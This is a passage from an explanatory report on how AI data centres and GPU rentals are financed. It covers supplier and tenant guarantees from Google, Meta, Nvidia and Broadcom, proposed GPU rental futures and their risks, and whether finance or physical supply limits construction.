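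Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, investors rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the work. Epoch AI suggests that possible construction delays and the conditions on Google's support explain the 7.75% interest rate, which is two percentage points more than the A2 investors receive. Lake Mariner has no comparable debt without Google's support, so nobody can calculate how much that support saved. The building lease is twice as long as Anthropic's chip lease. In the second five years, somebody will have to find revenue for the old chips or pay for new ones, and if Fluidstack can't cover its rent, Google will bear part of the cost.

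Meta's Hyperion campus uses a different kind of guarantee, called a residual value guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that lenders wanted a tenant for 20 years, while Meta wanted to be able to leave sooner. They settled on five four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, when the debt matures. Meta can give up part or all of the campus at each renewal. If it does, the owner puts that part up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a minimum set in the contract. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and a buyer paid $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

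Meta would be most likely to leave when it had too much capacity. Other companies would probably have too much then as well, so the sale price would be low just when the guarantee applied. The lenders accept this because Meta can afford to pay. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Lenders supplied 90% of the cost, so the owners put in $1 for every $10 of data centre.

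American accounting rules let Meta leave both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it is certain to pay for one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments in early 2026, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

The table compares borrowing with and without a stronger company's support.

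| Debt | Who supports it | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's five-year bonds | Meta | About 5.0% |
| CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan | CoreWeave and Meta | 5.9% |
| Hyperion | Meta, through leases and a residual value guarantee | 6.58% |
| Anthropic's chips, A2 | Anthropic and Broadcom | 5.75% |
| Anthropic's chips, B | Anthropic | 8.5% |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google | 7.75% |
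| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | CoreWeave | About 10% |

These debts differ in length and date, so small differences in borrowing cost mean little. Still, both deals that rely on Meta cost around one percentage point more than Meta's own borrowing. Lenders evidently don't see a guarantee, which has conditions and depends on how other companies perform, as equal to a bond from the guarantor.

### Nvidia's minimum rent for neoclouds

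Each of these deals depends on one large tenant. A neocloud that wants many customers on short contracts has no tenant to sign a five-year contract, so Nvidia has begun to guarantee a minimum rent. It promises, typically for six years, to take the capacity at an agreed price if the neocloud can't find customers who will pay more. In exchange, Nvidia takes a share of any revenue above that price.

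In an illustration by Nishball and colleagues, customers pay $6.75 an hour in the first year for a GPU in a GB300 system, Nvidia's minimum is $3.68 and its share is 40%. The neocloud keeps:

$3.68 + 60% × ($6.75 − $3.68) = $5.52

Nvidia gets the other $1.23. The next table applies the same terms to other market rents, assuming that Nvidia takes the capacity and re-rents it at the market rent when that rent is below the minimum.

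| Market rent | Neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $3.68 | −$1.68 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | 0 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $8.92 | $6.82 | +$2.10 |

Nvidia is in effect selling insurance against low rents, and the neocloud pays for it only when rents are high. The guaranteed minimum rent falls over time, averaging $2.36 over the six years and about $2.10 from the second year on. If the loan payments fall with it, this minimum would support a loan of about $48,000 on the $70,000 system, at a coverage ratio of 1.3 and 6% interest. That is 69% of the price, close to the 70% to 80% that banks typically lend in these deals.

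The arrangement protects lenders much better than owners. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a neocloud that rents out its chips a year at a time earns a return of 40.7% a year without the backstop and 25.4% with it. If it has to rely on Nvidia's minimum throughout, it can repay its loan but earns nothing or loses a little. Giving up so much profit makes sense only for neoclouds that can't borrow on good terms without the backstop, which is most of them.

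Nvidia's quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, confirms the outline of these agreements (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia had committed $36 billion to them by 26 July. A neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. In one early deal, Nvidia promised the Australian neocloud SharonAI $4.88 billion over six years for as many as 40,000 GPUs, or about $2.32 per GPU per hour. That is nearly 80% below the B300's spot rent in late November. Nvidia's rival AMD has offered similar support since 2025, by agreeing to rent back chips for which neoclouds can't find customers and use them for its own software development.

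### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest guarantee covers buildings and power. In August 2026 news outlets reported that Nvidia would guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. SB Energy belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in it (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

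Nvidia confirms the $105 billion but describes it as a cap. The guarantee covers only "defined portions of lease and power payments" on leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load. SB Energy will build in nine phases, and each guarantee generally starts with the lease on that phase. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to start in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Its exposure then declines over a 20-year lease as OpenAI pays. The cap works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a building and its power connection, presumably because the cap includes many years of payments.

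Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults or fails to make its lease payments. Even then, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, the owner, SB Energy, must first look for a new tenant at the same price and, if that fails, for a buyer. Nvidia owes any remaining shortfall below a guaranteed minimum value. It can also choose to take over the lease. How much Nvidia would owe therefore depends on those minimum values, and State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) notes that Nvidia left them out of its August announcement.

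OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia spends on the guarantee, but this is weak protection because the promise would come due only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent. State of AI dismisses the promise for that reason. Nvidia might still get some money back, since a company can miss payments and recover, and creditors of a bankrupt company are usually repaid in part. The guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so until then lenders are in practice relying on Nvidia's rating instead of OpenAI's.

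In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of chips there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. If Nvidia had a 20% chance of having to pay half the cap, its expected cost would be $10.5 billion, equivalent to a 5% to 7% discount on one generation. The deal looks less favourable to Nvidia if chips are scarce, because it could then sell them to another buyer without a guarantee.

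Critics call the financing circular because SB Energy will borrow on Nvidia's credit to build a site whose tenant, OpenAI, will buy Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's sales will depend on its own promises. Nvidia's answer is "No. OpenAI will pay the lease", which will be true for as long as OpenAI can pay.

Nvidia's total guarantees rose to $118 billion by late October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under them. This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, because nearly all of the total relates to leases in Ohio that won't start until 2028.

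### When the guarantor needs the same customers

Most of these promises ultimately depend on a few AI companies. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on other companies' assets. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. This figure may overlap with the leases. The cloud payments fall due only as the providers deliver the capacity, so construction delays would postpone them.

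Anthropic's own customers have made no such commitment. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A take-or-pay contract moves the risk of losing customers from the neocloud to the AI lab, and a backstop moves part of that risk to the chip supplier.

The supplier is badly placed to bear this risk if demand for AI falls. Broadcom would sell fewer chips just as it had to cover Anthropic's debt, and the racks would fetch little because other companies would also have spare capacity. Broadcom may also have lent Anthropic money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of being due in cash. At 9%, each dollar owed becomes $1.54 after five years. If Broadcom holds these notes, it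 could lose far more than $29 billion in a default. And if Anthropic is paying some of its rent with borrowed money, paying on time is weaker evidence that it can afford the lease.

State of AI makes a similar argument about Ohio, where Nvidia would need a new tenant for a huge rural campus shortly after OpenAI, the best-known AI lab, had failed to pay its rent. No site of that kind has ever come back onto the market. Nvidia replies that many kinds of customer can use its chips, so another company could take over the capacity. That is plausible if OpenAI fails because its rivals win, but much less plausible if the whole industry shrinks.

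Stock prices suggest that investors see the connection. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in American data-centre landlords used to move by about 0.5% when the market moved by 1%, and now move by about 1%. Long leases were supposed to make these companies less sensitive to the economy than most companies.

Suppliers have one advantage over banks: they can use the chips they take back after a default. By July, Nvidia had committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for its own research, so it could use some idle chips itself. Broadcom and Google know other companies that run TPUs and might take over the capacity. A guarantee from such a supplier therefore reduces the total loss from a default as well as shifting it from the lender to the guarantor, but only to the extent that the guarantor or its contacts can use the idle capacity.

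### How much more suppliers can guarantee

Nvidia could easily cover its present guarantees if its business held up. It earned $64.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), so the full $118 billion of guarantees is less than two quarters' profit. But that total appears to leave out some of its other commitments. In July the company separately listed the $36 billion of minimum-rent agreements and $20 billion of data-centre leases that it had signed but expected to pass on to other companies. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. In a slump, Nvidia would have to pay for parts that were no longer in demand while also paying out on its guarantees.

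Broadcom (2026) presents the Anthropic deal as the first in a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts, which Apollo (2026) expects to run through 2028. If every gigawatt cost as much as the first and Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt, its guarantees would total about $600 billion. The actual total should be lower, because the first deal covers somewhat more than a gigawatt and early loans will be partly repaid by the time later ones begin. Lenders may also ask for less support once they have seen Anthropic pay for a few years. Even so, few companies could guarantee a large fraction of $600 billion.

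Shareholders may object to a supplier's guarantees well before the supplier runs out of money. Nvidia considered guaranteeing about $250 billion for the Ohio campus, according to reports that Fortune (2026) cites, but settled on $105 billion after investors complained about the risk. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was taking "a very strong look" at which businesses it would help finance.

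Nishball and colleagues forecast that AI debt will exceed $7 trillion by 2029, about 60 times Nvidia's current guarantees, and conclude that hyperscalers' balance sheets can't support that much borrowing either. This would be true even if the total were much smaller. Unless lenders accept some of the risk that rents will fall, neoclouds that can't find a guarantor will have to pay interest of 10% or more, or build less.

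## Futures contracts on GPU rental prices

A neocloud that can't find a guarantor could instead sell futures to pass the risk of falling rents to traders. A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery or cash settlement on a later date. Farmers use futures to fix the price of a crop before the harvest. Several exchanges want to list futures on the rent of Nvidia chips, but as of mid-November 2026 regulators had not yet approved the largest planned market, at the Chicago exchange company CME Group.

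### How a neocloud would fix its rent

Suppose a neocloud worries that rents will fall before June and sells a June future on a rental index at $3.00 per GPU-hour. If the index is at $2.00 when the contract settles, the buyer pays the neocloud $1.00 for every hour covered. If the index is at $4.00, the neocloud pays the buyer $1.00 per hour. No chips change hands, and a neocloud whose own rent matches the index ends up with $3.00 an hour either way.

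A neocloud's own rent seldom matches the index exactly. If the index falls to $2.00 but the neocloud's rent falls to $1.70, its income is:

futures price + (own rent − index) = $3.00 + ($1.70 − $2.00) = $2.70

The futures contract offset $1.00 of the $1.30 fall and left $0.30 unhedged. Traders call the risk of such a gap basis risk. The table shows how the gap can go in either direction.

| Index at settlement | Neocloud's own rent | Gain or loss on the future | Hourly income |
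|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | +$1.00 | $3.00 |
| $2.00 | $1.70 | +$1.00 | $2.70 |
| $4.00 | $4.00 | −$1.00 | $3.00 |
| $4.00 | $3.00 | −$1.00 | $2.00 |

In the last row, the neocloud has already promised its chips to a customer at a fixed $3.00, so the future adds risk. Futures are useful for hours that a neocloud hasn't yet rented out. They fix the price but not the number of hours customers rent. If the index and the neocloud's rent both fall to $2.00 and customers take 70% of the hours, the neocloud earns $1.40 in rent and $1.00 on the future for each hour it hedged, a total of $2.40.

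### CME's contracts and their delay

According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), one contract would be based on the rental price of an H100 and the other on that of a B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month, so its value changes by $7.30 when the price per GPU-hour moves by a cent. CME would list a contract for each of the next 36 months and settle it in cash. A customer who isn't a member of the exchange would pay $5.50 to trade a contract and $1.35 to settle it, a total of less than a cent per GPU-hour.

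The contracts settle on Silicon Data indices, which CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes as measures of on-demand rents at neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers. A neocloud hedging 1,000 H100s for one month would sell 1,000 contracts. With the numbers above, it would gain $730,000 on the futures but still end up $219,000 short of its planned $2.19 million.

CME scheduled the first trades for 5 October 2026, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. On 19 August the CFTC asked the public whether the rental market was ready for futures. Comments were due by 20 October, according to the lawyers Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time for the scheduled start.

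*CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) reports that on 23 October CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was hoping for approval "sooner rather than later". By the end of that month the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and the exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). In mid-November CME's website gave the launch as "later this year". The contracts therefore have no trading volume, forward curve or open interest (the number of contracts traders hold at a given time).

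Smaller contracts already trade on Kalshi, the prediction market. *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (Smalera, 2026) describes weekly and monthly contracts that reach a year ahead and settle on Ornn's index. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that Duffy has asked why CME faces a long review when Kalshi offers something similar. Kalshi combines its contract prices into forward curves for the B200, H200 and A100. The curves are a weak guide to future rents so far, since Kalshi's traders wrongly doubted in June that B200 rents would pass their May peak.

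Silicon Data's own forward curve extends 36 months ahead, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company models it from rental data, so nobody has to trade at those prices. SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* reports that long contracts were hardly cheaper than on-demand rentals when the curve appeared in April. That could mean customers expected rental prices to stay high, or only that they would pay extra for certainty during a shortage.

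### The rival exchanges

At least three other American exchanges plan to compete with CME. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced in May that it would use Ornn's index of live-traded spot prices (FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*). Architect Financial Technologies (2026), run by Brett Harrison, plans a new exchange that uses indices from Compute Desk, a price-data firm. Nodal Exchange (2026), which specialises in electricity futures, has also chosen Compute Desk.

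| Exchange | Index | Chips | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100, B200 | Cash |
| ICE | Ornn | Major chip types | Not specified in the announcement |
| Architect | Compute Desk | H100, H200, B200, B300 | Traders can convert futures into GPU capacity |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell | Cash |

Architect's conversion service lets holders of a future exchange it for GPU capacity, which helps to keep the future's price close to the price of that capacity. If the future costs less, someone will buy it and take the capacity. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* describes the service as a form of physical settlement. The service will work only if enough providers agree to supply chips that meet a common standard.

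Competition may show which index tracks actual rental prices best. It could also divide a small number of traders among several contracts on the same chip, leaving too few in each.

### What a forward price would change for lenders

A traded forward price could raise the rent that a lender is willing to assume, if the borrower sells futures at that price. A lender financing the $70,000 GPU system from the earlier examples might fear a rent of $2.00 an hour. If the neocloud sells three years of futures at $3.00, the lender can count on about $3.00 for those years and $2.00 for the last two. The table assumes the earlier coverage ratio of 1.3, 6% interest, and loan payments that fall when the hedge ends.

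| Rent the lender counts on | Loan | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 for five years | $31,100 | 44% |
| $2.70 for three years, then $2.00 | $42,600 | 61% |
| $3.00 for three years, then $2.00 | $47,600 | 68% |
| $3.00 for five years | $57,000 | 81% |

A three-year hedge with no basis risk raises the loan almost two-thirds of the way from the smallest to the largest. Each dollar of the neocloud's own money then buys $3.12 of equipment instead of $1.80. If the lender sets aside $0.30 an hour for basis risk, the loan is $5,000 smaller.

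Futures that run 36 months can't cover the last two years of a five-year loan. If the chips arrive a year after the lender commits its money, the futures cover only two years of rent. The neocloud can sell each new month as CME lists it, but only at that day's price, which will be low if rents have already collapsed.

The problem is worse for a neocloud with customers under contract. For CoreWeave's August loan, for example, CME's curve would cover roughly the three years in which customers have already promised to pay, but not the period after that, which is the one lenders have doubts about.

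A lender might also use the curve as a forecast, without requiring a hedge, but that is riskier. The price of oil for delivery next year can't rise far above today's price, because traders would buy oil now, store it and sell futures. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so GPU futures lack this link to today's price, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Their price depends on the rent traders expect and on what they charge for taking the risk. If anxious neoclouds greatly outnumber buyers, they will have to sell below the rent most people expect, and a lender who reads the curve as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

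Supporters expect hedging to make borrowing cheaper. Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*, quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, who calls it essential to reducing the cost of capital. DRW has invested in Silicon Data. In *Financing Small AI Data Centers*, gasteizresearch, who has less of a financial stake, writes from a lender's position and doubts that most borrowers could hedge well enough to protect a loan. The essay suggests that a commodity trader should sign the long contract with the data centre, rent out the capacity on shorter terms and manage the price risk. The lender would then depend on the trader's credit, much as it now depends on Meta's or Nvidia's.

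### Differing clusters and private deals

GPU compute is harder to standardise than crude oil, which futures contracts specify by grade and place of delivery. Two clusters of the same chip can differ in networking, memory, cooling and software. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs varies by as much as 38%, according to the AI news site Transformer. The industry also hasn't agreed on a unit. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count at least five meanings of "standard compute unit", including one that CME and Silicon Data announced in May for converting time on other chips into H100-hours.

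Separate contracts for the H100 and the B200 avoid that conversion, but they leave the owners of other chips with a poor hedge. In the last week of November the B200's rent rose while the B300's fell, so a B300 owner who had sold B200 futures would have lost money on both the futures and the rent. New chip generations also arrive every 18 to 24 months, which Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, sees as an obstacle to futures on the chips themselves. A three-year contract outlasts the period in which its chip is the newest, so the exchange has to keep adding contracts and traders have to keep moving to them.

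Harrison replies that Compute Desk adjusts each rental for configuration and location, and that no index matches every deal. Oil producers face basis risk too. But the gaps in GPU rents have been very large. In autumn 2026 the H200's price on Ornn's index rose by about $3.20 an hour while advertised rates barely moved. A neocloud that charged advertised rates and had sold futures on Ornn's index would have lost more than $3 an hour on chips it was renting out for about $4.60.

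Most of the money in GPU rentals is in private contracts, which an index may miss altogether. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC asks whether it should allow a future that settles on data it may be unable to observe or verify. Harrison argues that hedging part of the industry's risk is still worthwhile. That is reasonable for a neocloud that rents by the hour or the month, but less convincing for one that signs yearly contracts, because short-term and yearly prices can diverge for months, as they did for H100s in the winter of 2025–26.

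### Whether someone could manipulate the index

A company that bought 100,000 contracts for a single month would gain $7.3 million if it could push the settlement price up by ten cents. According to the CFTC, a provider might try to do this by changing a posted rate, moving capacity onto or off a marketplace whose prices enter the index, or making or refusing deals while the index firm is collecting prices. A provider whose chips are sold out can raise its posted rate without losing sales, since it has no chips left to rent.

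Providers have a reason to inflate the prices they report even if they never trade futures, because lenders may value their chips by the same index that the futures use. David Wender, a former trader whom Transformer interviewed, warns that a provider could report a high GPU price and quietly discount storage in the same package. But neoclouds that have sold futures would gain from a low settlement price.

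Wilson says Silicon Data's indices are hard to manipulate because they use prices from many neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, a marketplace, without relying on a few hyperscalers. But he co-founded Compute Exchange, and CME's venture arm and DRW have both invested in Silicon Data. Ornn argues that existing law protects against manipulation and that the CFTC should apply it to these contracts (Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*).

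Existing law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but enforcing this is harder. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology firms whose prices feed the indices. An exchange could address this by using only indices whose contributors agree to open their records, an arrangement the CFTC has asked about. Completed rentals are also harder to fake than posted rates, though two companies could still agree to trade at an invented price.

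### Who would buy the futures

To hedge 100,000 chips for three years, a neocloud would have to find buyers for 3.6 million contracts, worth $7.9 billion at $3.00 per chip per hour. CME presumably expects a small market at first, since it set the minimum size for a block trade, a large deal that two parties negotiate privately, at five contracts, or about $11,000.

AI companies that fear higher rents are the obvious buyers of GPU futures, but Smalera points out that the largest ones fixed their costs long ago through private contracts and so have little need for them. GPU futures are also a poor fit for companies that buy AI by the token, because token prices can fall while chip rents rise, as they did in autumn 2026. Xing proposes token futures for these companies. In simulations that depend on Xing's assumptions about how prices behave, the contracts cut the volatility of the companies'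 computing costs by 62% to 78%.

That leaves smaller AI developers and speculators. Speculators are useful because they take on risks that neoclouds want to get rid of, and large swings in GPU rental prices will attract them. Frank Partnoy, a law professor at Berkeley, warns in *Transformer* that the risk may end up with the people who understand it least, such as small investors.

Xing also applies five conditions for a successful futures market from a 1986 study by Black. The price must be volatile, the spot market must be large, the product must be standard, many companies must want to hedge, and they must have no good substitute for futures. GPU rents are volatile. The last condition looks the least well met, because long contracts and Nvidia's minimum rent already protect many neoclouds for longer than 36 months. Futures would be most useful to companies without that protection.

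### Margin calls

Exchanges require both the buyer and the seller of a future to put up a deposit, called margin, and to pay their losses every day. A clearing house stands between them and, if one defaults, covers the loss from these deposits and its own funds. This makes a future safer than a promise of computing capacity from a single seller, who may fail before delivering it. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats the risk of such a failure as a central part of the price of these promises.

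Daily margin payments can still ruin a neocloud whose hedge is working. Suppose it has sold three years of futures on 10,000 chips. If the futures price for every month rises by $1.00 an hour, it must pay $263 million in cash at once, while the offsetting higher rents arrive over three years. Between early March and late April 2026, the B200's rent rose by $2.64 an hour. If futures prices for all months had risen by as much, the neocloud would have owed $694 million, about what the chips cost at $70,000 each. Prices for distant months would probably have risen less, but a lender would still need to see a large credit line for margin before relying on the hedge.

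A private swap, in which a bank promises the same payments as a future, could avoid the need for daily cash if the bank accepted the cluster as security instead. The bank would then carry the default risk that a clearing house is meant to remove. Kalshi suggests using its curves as a reference price for such swaps.

Margin calls can also spread losses to people who have nothing to do with data centres. If rents collapsed, traders who had bought futures would have to sell other assets to raise cash, which could push down the prices of those assets and trigger more margin calls. Transformer compares this with the nickel market and with British pension funds, where rapid price moves forced heavily indebted investors to sell. Clearing and collateral don't prevent such forced sales, though they are usually said to keep one trader's failure from bringing down another.

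Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, sees the greater danger in the debt behind the data centres, which would go bad in a collapse with or without futures. If that happened, futures would help some lenders, because buyers of the contracts would be paying neoclouds that had hedged just as those companies' rental income fell. Losses would reach other investors faster, but the banks and funds that lent against the chips would bear less of them.

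### Enron's bandwidth market

The energy company Enron tried and failed to turn broadband capacity into a traded commodity around 2000. Like compute, bandwidth can't be stored if it goes unsold, and Xing's comparison of commodities lists no current futures market for it. Enron's larger electricity business did more harm. Its traders used private contracts and their influence over supply to create shortages in California, where wholesale prices rose by 800% and hundreds of thousands of people faced blackouts. Transformer considers a repeat unlikely because compute futures would trade on regulated exchanges and be backed by collateral.

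Electricity, like compute, can't be stored in bulk, yet it has mature futures markets, so a futures market can work without storage. But electricity is much more uniform than compute, and traders can check its futures against prices that grid operators publish. The compliance executive Ty Greenberg observes in Kutler's article that no law makes companies report what they pay for compute. Requiring them to report large rental contracts, even with the names removed, would probably do more to make GPU futures reliable than adding another competing index.

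## Whether money or physical supply limits construction

Lenders' caution reduces the world's computing capacity only if construction is limited by a lack of money. When chip makers have sold everything they can produce, another buyer takes the chips that a neocloud couldn't get a loan to buy, so total capacity stays the same but different companies own it.

### How to tell which is scarce

Finance limits construction if cheaper borrowing would lead builders to bring more capacity into service. If it would only lead them to bid up the price of the same chips and sites, the limit is physical supply.

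Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose cheaper money cuts the yearly cost of owning equipment by *x*% at today's equipment prices. Builders order more, suppliers charge more, and the results are roughly:

% change in equipment installed = *x* × *S* × *D* / (*S* + *D*)

% change in equipment prices = *x* × *D* / (*S* + *D*)

*S* is the elasticity of supply of chips and sites, and *D* is the elasticity of builders' demand for them. In the earlier example of a $70,000 GPU system, lowering the cost of capital from 10% to 6% cuts the yearly charge by 10%. The elasticities used here are invented. If *D* is 1.5 and *S* is only 0.1 because factories are full, builders install 1% more equipment and pay 9% more for it, so most of the benefit goes to chip makers and the owners of sites with power. If *S* is 3 instead, builders install 10% more and pay 3% more.

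Whether money or physical supply limits construction depends on how much time suppliers have to expand. Cheaper financing can do little to raise chip output this quarter, but over several years it can pay for chip factories, turbines and power lines. The limit also differs between companies. A neocloud may be unable to get a loan while Microsoft has cash to spend and is waiting for buildings.

Nobody can run this experiment on the whole industry, so analysts have to rely on indirect signs.

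| | If physical supply is the limit | If finance is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sold out, with long waits | Unsold, or sold with the supplier's guarantee |
| Sites with power and permits | Tenants compete for them | They wait for a loan |
| Effect of cheaper loans | Equipment prices rise | More equipment goes into service |
| When one neocloud can't borrow | Another company takes its chips | Nobody takes them |

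Some of these signs are ambiguous. Nvidia's guarantees suggest that finance is scarce, because a supplier with enough cash buyers has little need to help anyone borrow. But according to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia also wants to avoid depending on a few hyperscalers that are designing their own chips. Unsold chips could also mean that customers want less compute, in which case cheaper loans wouldn't help much.

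### From data-centre space to chips to finance

The constraint on growth has changed quickly. According to Nishball and colleagues, writing in July 2026, a shortage of data-centre space held back growth in 2025. By early 2026 the supply of space had improved considerably, and chip production had become the limit. By mid-2026 finance had become "one of the most significant obstacles" to making large amounts of compute available to everyone.

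The word "everyone" matters because the article is mainly about start-ups and other customers who want compute for a year or less, and the neoclouds that would serve them. It doesn't say that hyperscalers had run out of money. Physical shortages also continued. A neocloud with Nvidia's guarantee and a willing lender could still struggle to find data-centre space, so Nvidia began guaranteeing building leases as well.

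A physical shortage can also cause a financial one by raising prices. Memory and servers, for example, became more expensive in the spring. Suppose the price of the $70,000 system rises by 10% to $77,000, but the lender, who bases the loan on future rent, still offers $57,000. The builder now needs $20,000 of its own money instead of $13,000, an increase of more than half.

Electricity is also slow to obtain. Waits for a grid connection exceed five years in some American regions, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. Suppliers quote four to seven years for new gas turbines, and transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. Builders who can't wait can build their own power plants. The study finds that solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network would be the cheapest of the options it compares in 85% of American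 locations, once the value of opening sooner is counted. The share would be 55% if gas turbines arrived faster.

Solar power of this kind costs roughly 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, judging by the study's finding that direct current saves 18%, or 9 cents, compared with an alternating-current version. An H100 with its cooling draws about one kilowatt, so its electricity would cost some 30 cents an hour more than grid power at 10 cents. An owner who could rent the chip out for about $3 an hour would gladly pay that to open two or three years earlier. Because sunlight is free, nearly all of the 40 cents goes on panels and batteries, which have to be bought before the site earns anything, so a builder who avoids the wait for a grid connection this way has to borrow more.

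### Local opposition and the loan decision

Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, appearance and the risk of higher electricity bills. At least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion met local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Data Center Watch, cited in *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Idaho Business Review. Many of those projects will still go ahead, as a $16 billion project in Michigan is, so the $130 billion overstates the construction lost to opposition.

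State governments can stop more projects at once. Maine's legislature passed a ban until November 2027 on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, as The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports. The Democratic victory in the November midterm elections made investors more nervous about oversight of data centres.

Lenders treat all of this as credit risk. Karen Fang of Bank of America told Reuters that she looks first at a project's readiness, including permits, approvals and support from nearby residents. The developer CyrusOne can draw some of the money for new construction from a $9.7 billion credit line only when the permits and leases are in place. Asthana (2026), in *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite*, finds that lenders in Asia give similar weight to electricity supply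 and readiness to build.

Credit conditions are hard to interpret because a bank that turns down a site with no power connection may have plenty of money, and cheaper loans wouldn't get the site built. According to 高's summary of its research in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*, Morgan Stanley thinks doubts about permits, power and leases explain most of the swings in spreads on secured data-centre bonds. Spreads move less on bonds for finished buildings that already have tenants.

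American export policy has had a similar effect. In late November, El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reported that banks were holding back large loans for Asian data centres because new American chip restrictions might hurt their clients.

### SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI on different borrowers

Five weeks after SemiAnalysis identified finance as a major obstacle, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It cited the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's chips and buildings. Investors agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $47 billion in May, so they were lending against expected growth.

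The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different borrowers. Epoch AI studied Anthropic, a famous lab whose suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to cover many of the losses, and it limited its conclusion to the near term and to deals with similar support. Nishball and colleagues wrote about neoclouds without such support, which few lenders wanted to finance. Both found that lenders had plenty of money for guaranteed deals. Epoch AI also found that some investors would lend without a guarantee, since they bought the $4.5 billion of Anthropic's debt that Broadcom doesn't cover.

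Epoch AI expected that as Anthropic made its payments, more institutions would become comfortable with this kind of debt, and later deals would be larger and cheaper. Nishball and colleagues feared that hyperscalers would reach the limit of what they could guarantee before lenders learned to lend without those guarantees. One successful borrower shows that such a deal is possible but can't settle the disagreement, because labs that failed to raise money rarely publish the terms they were offered.

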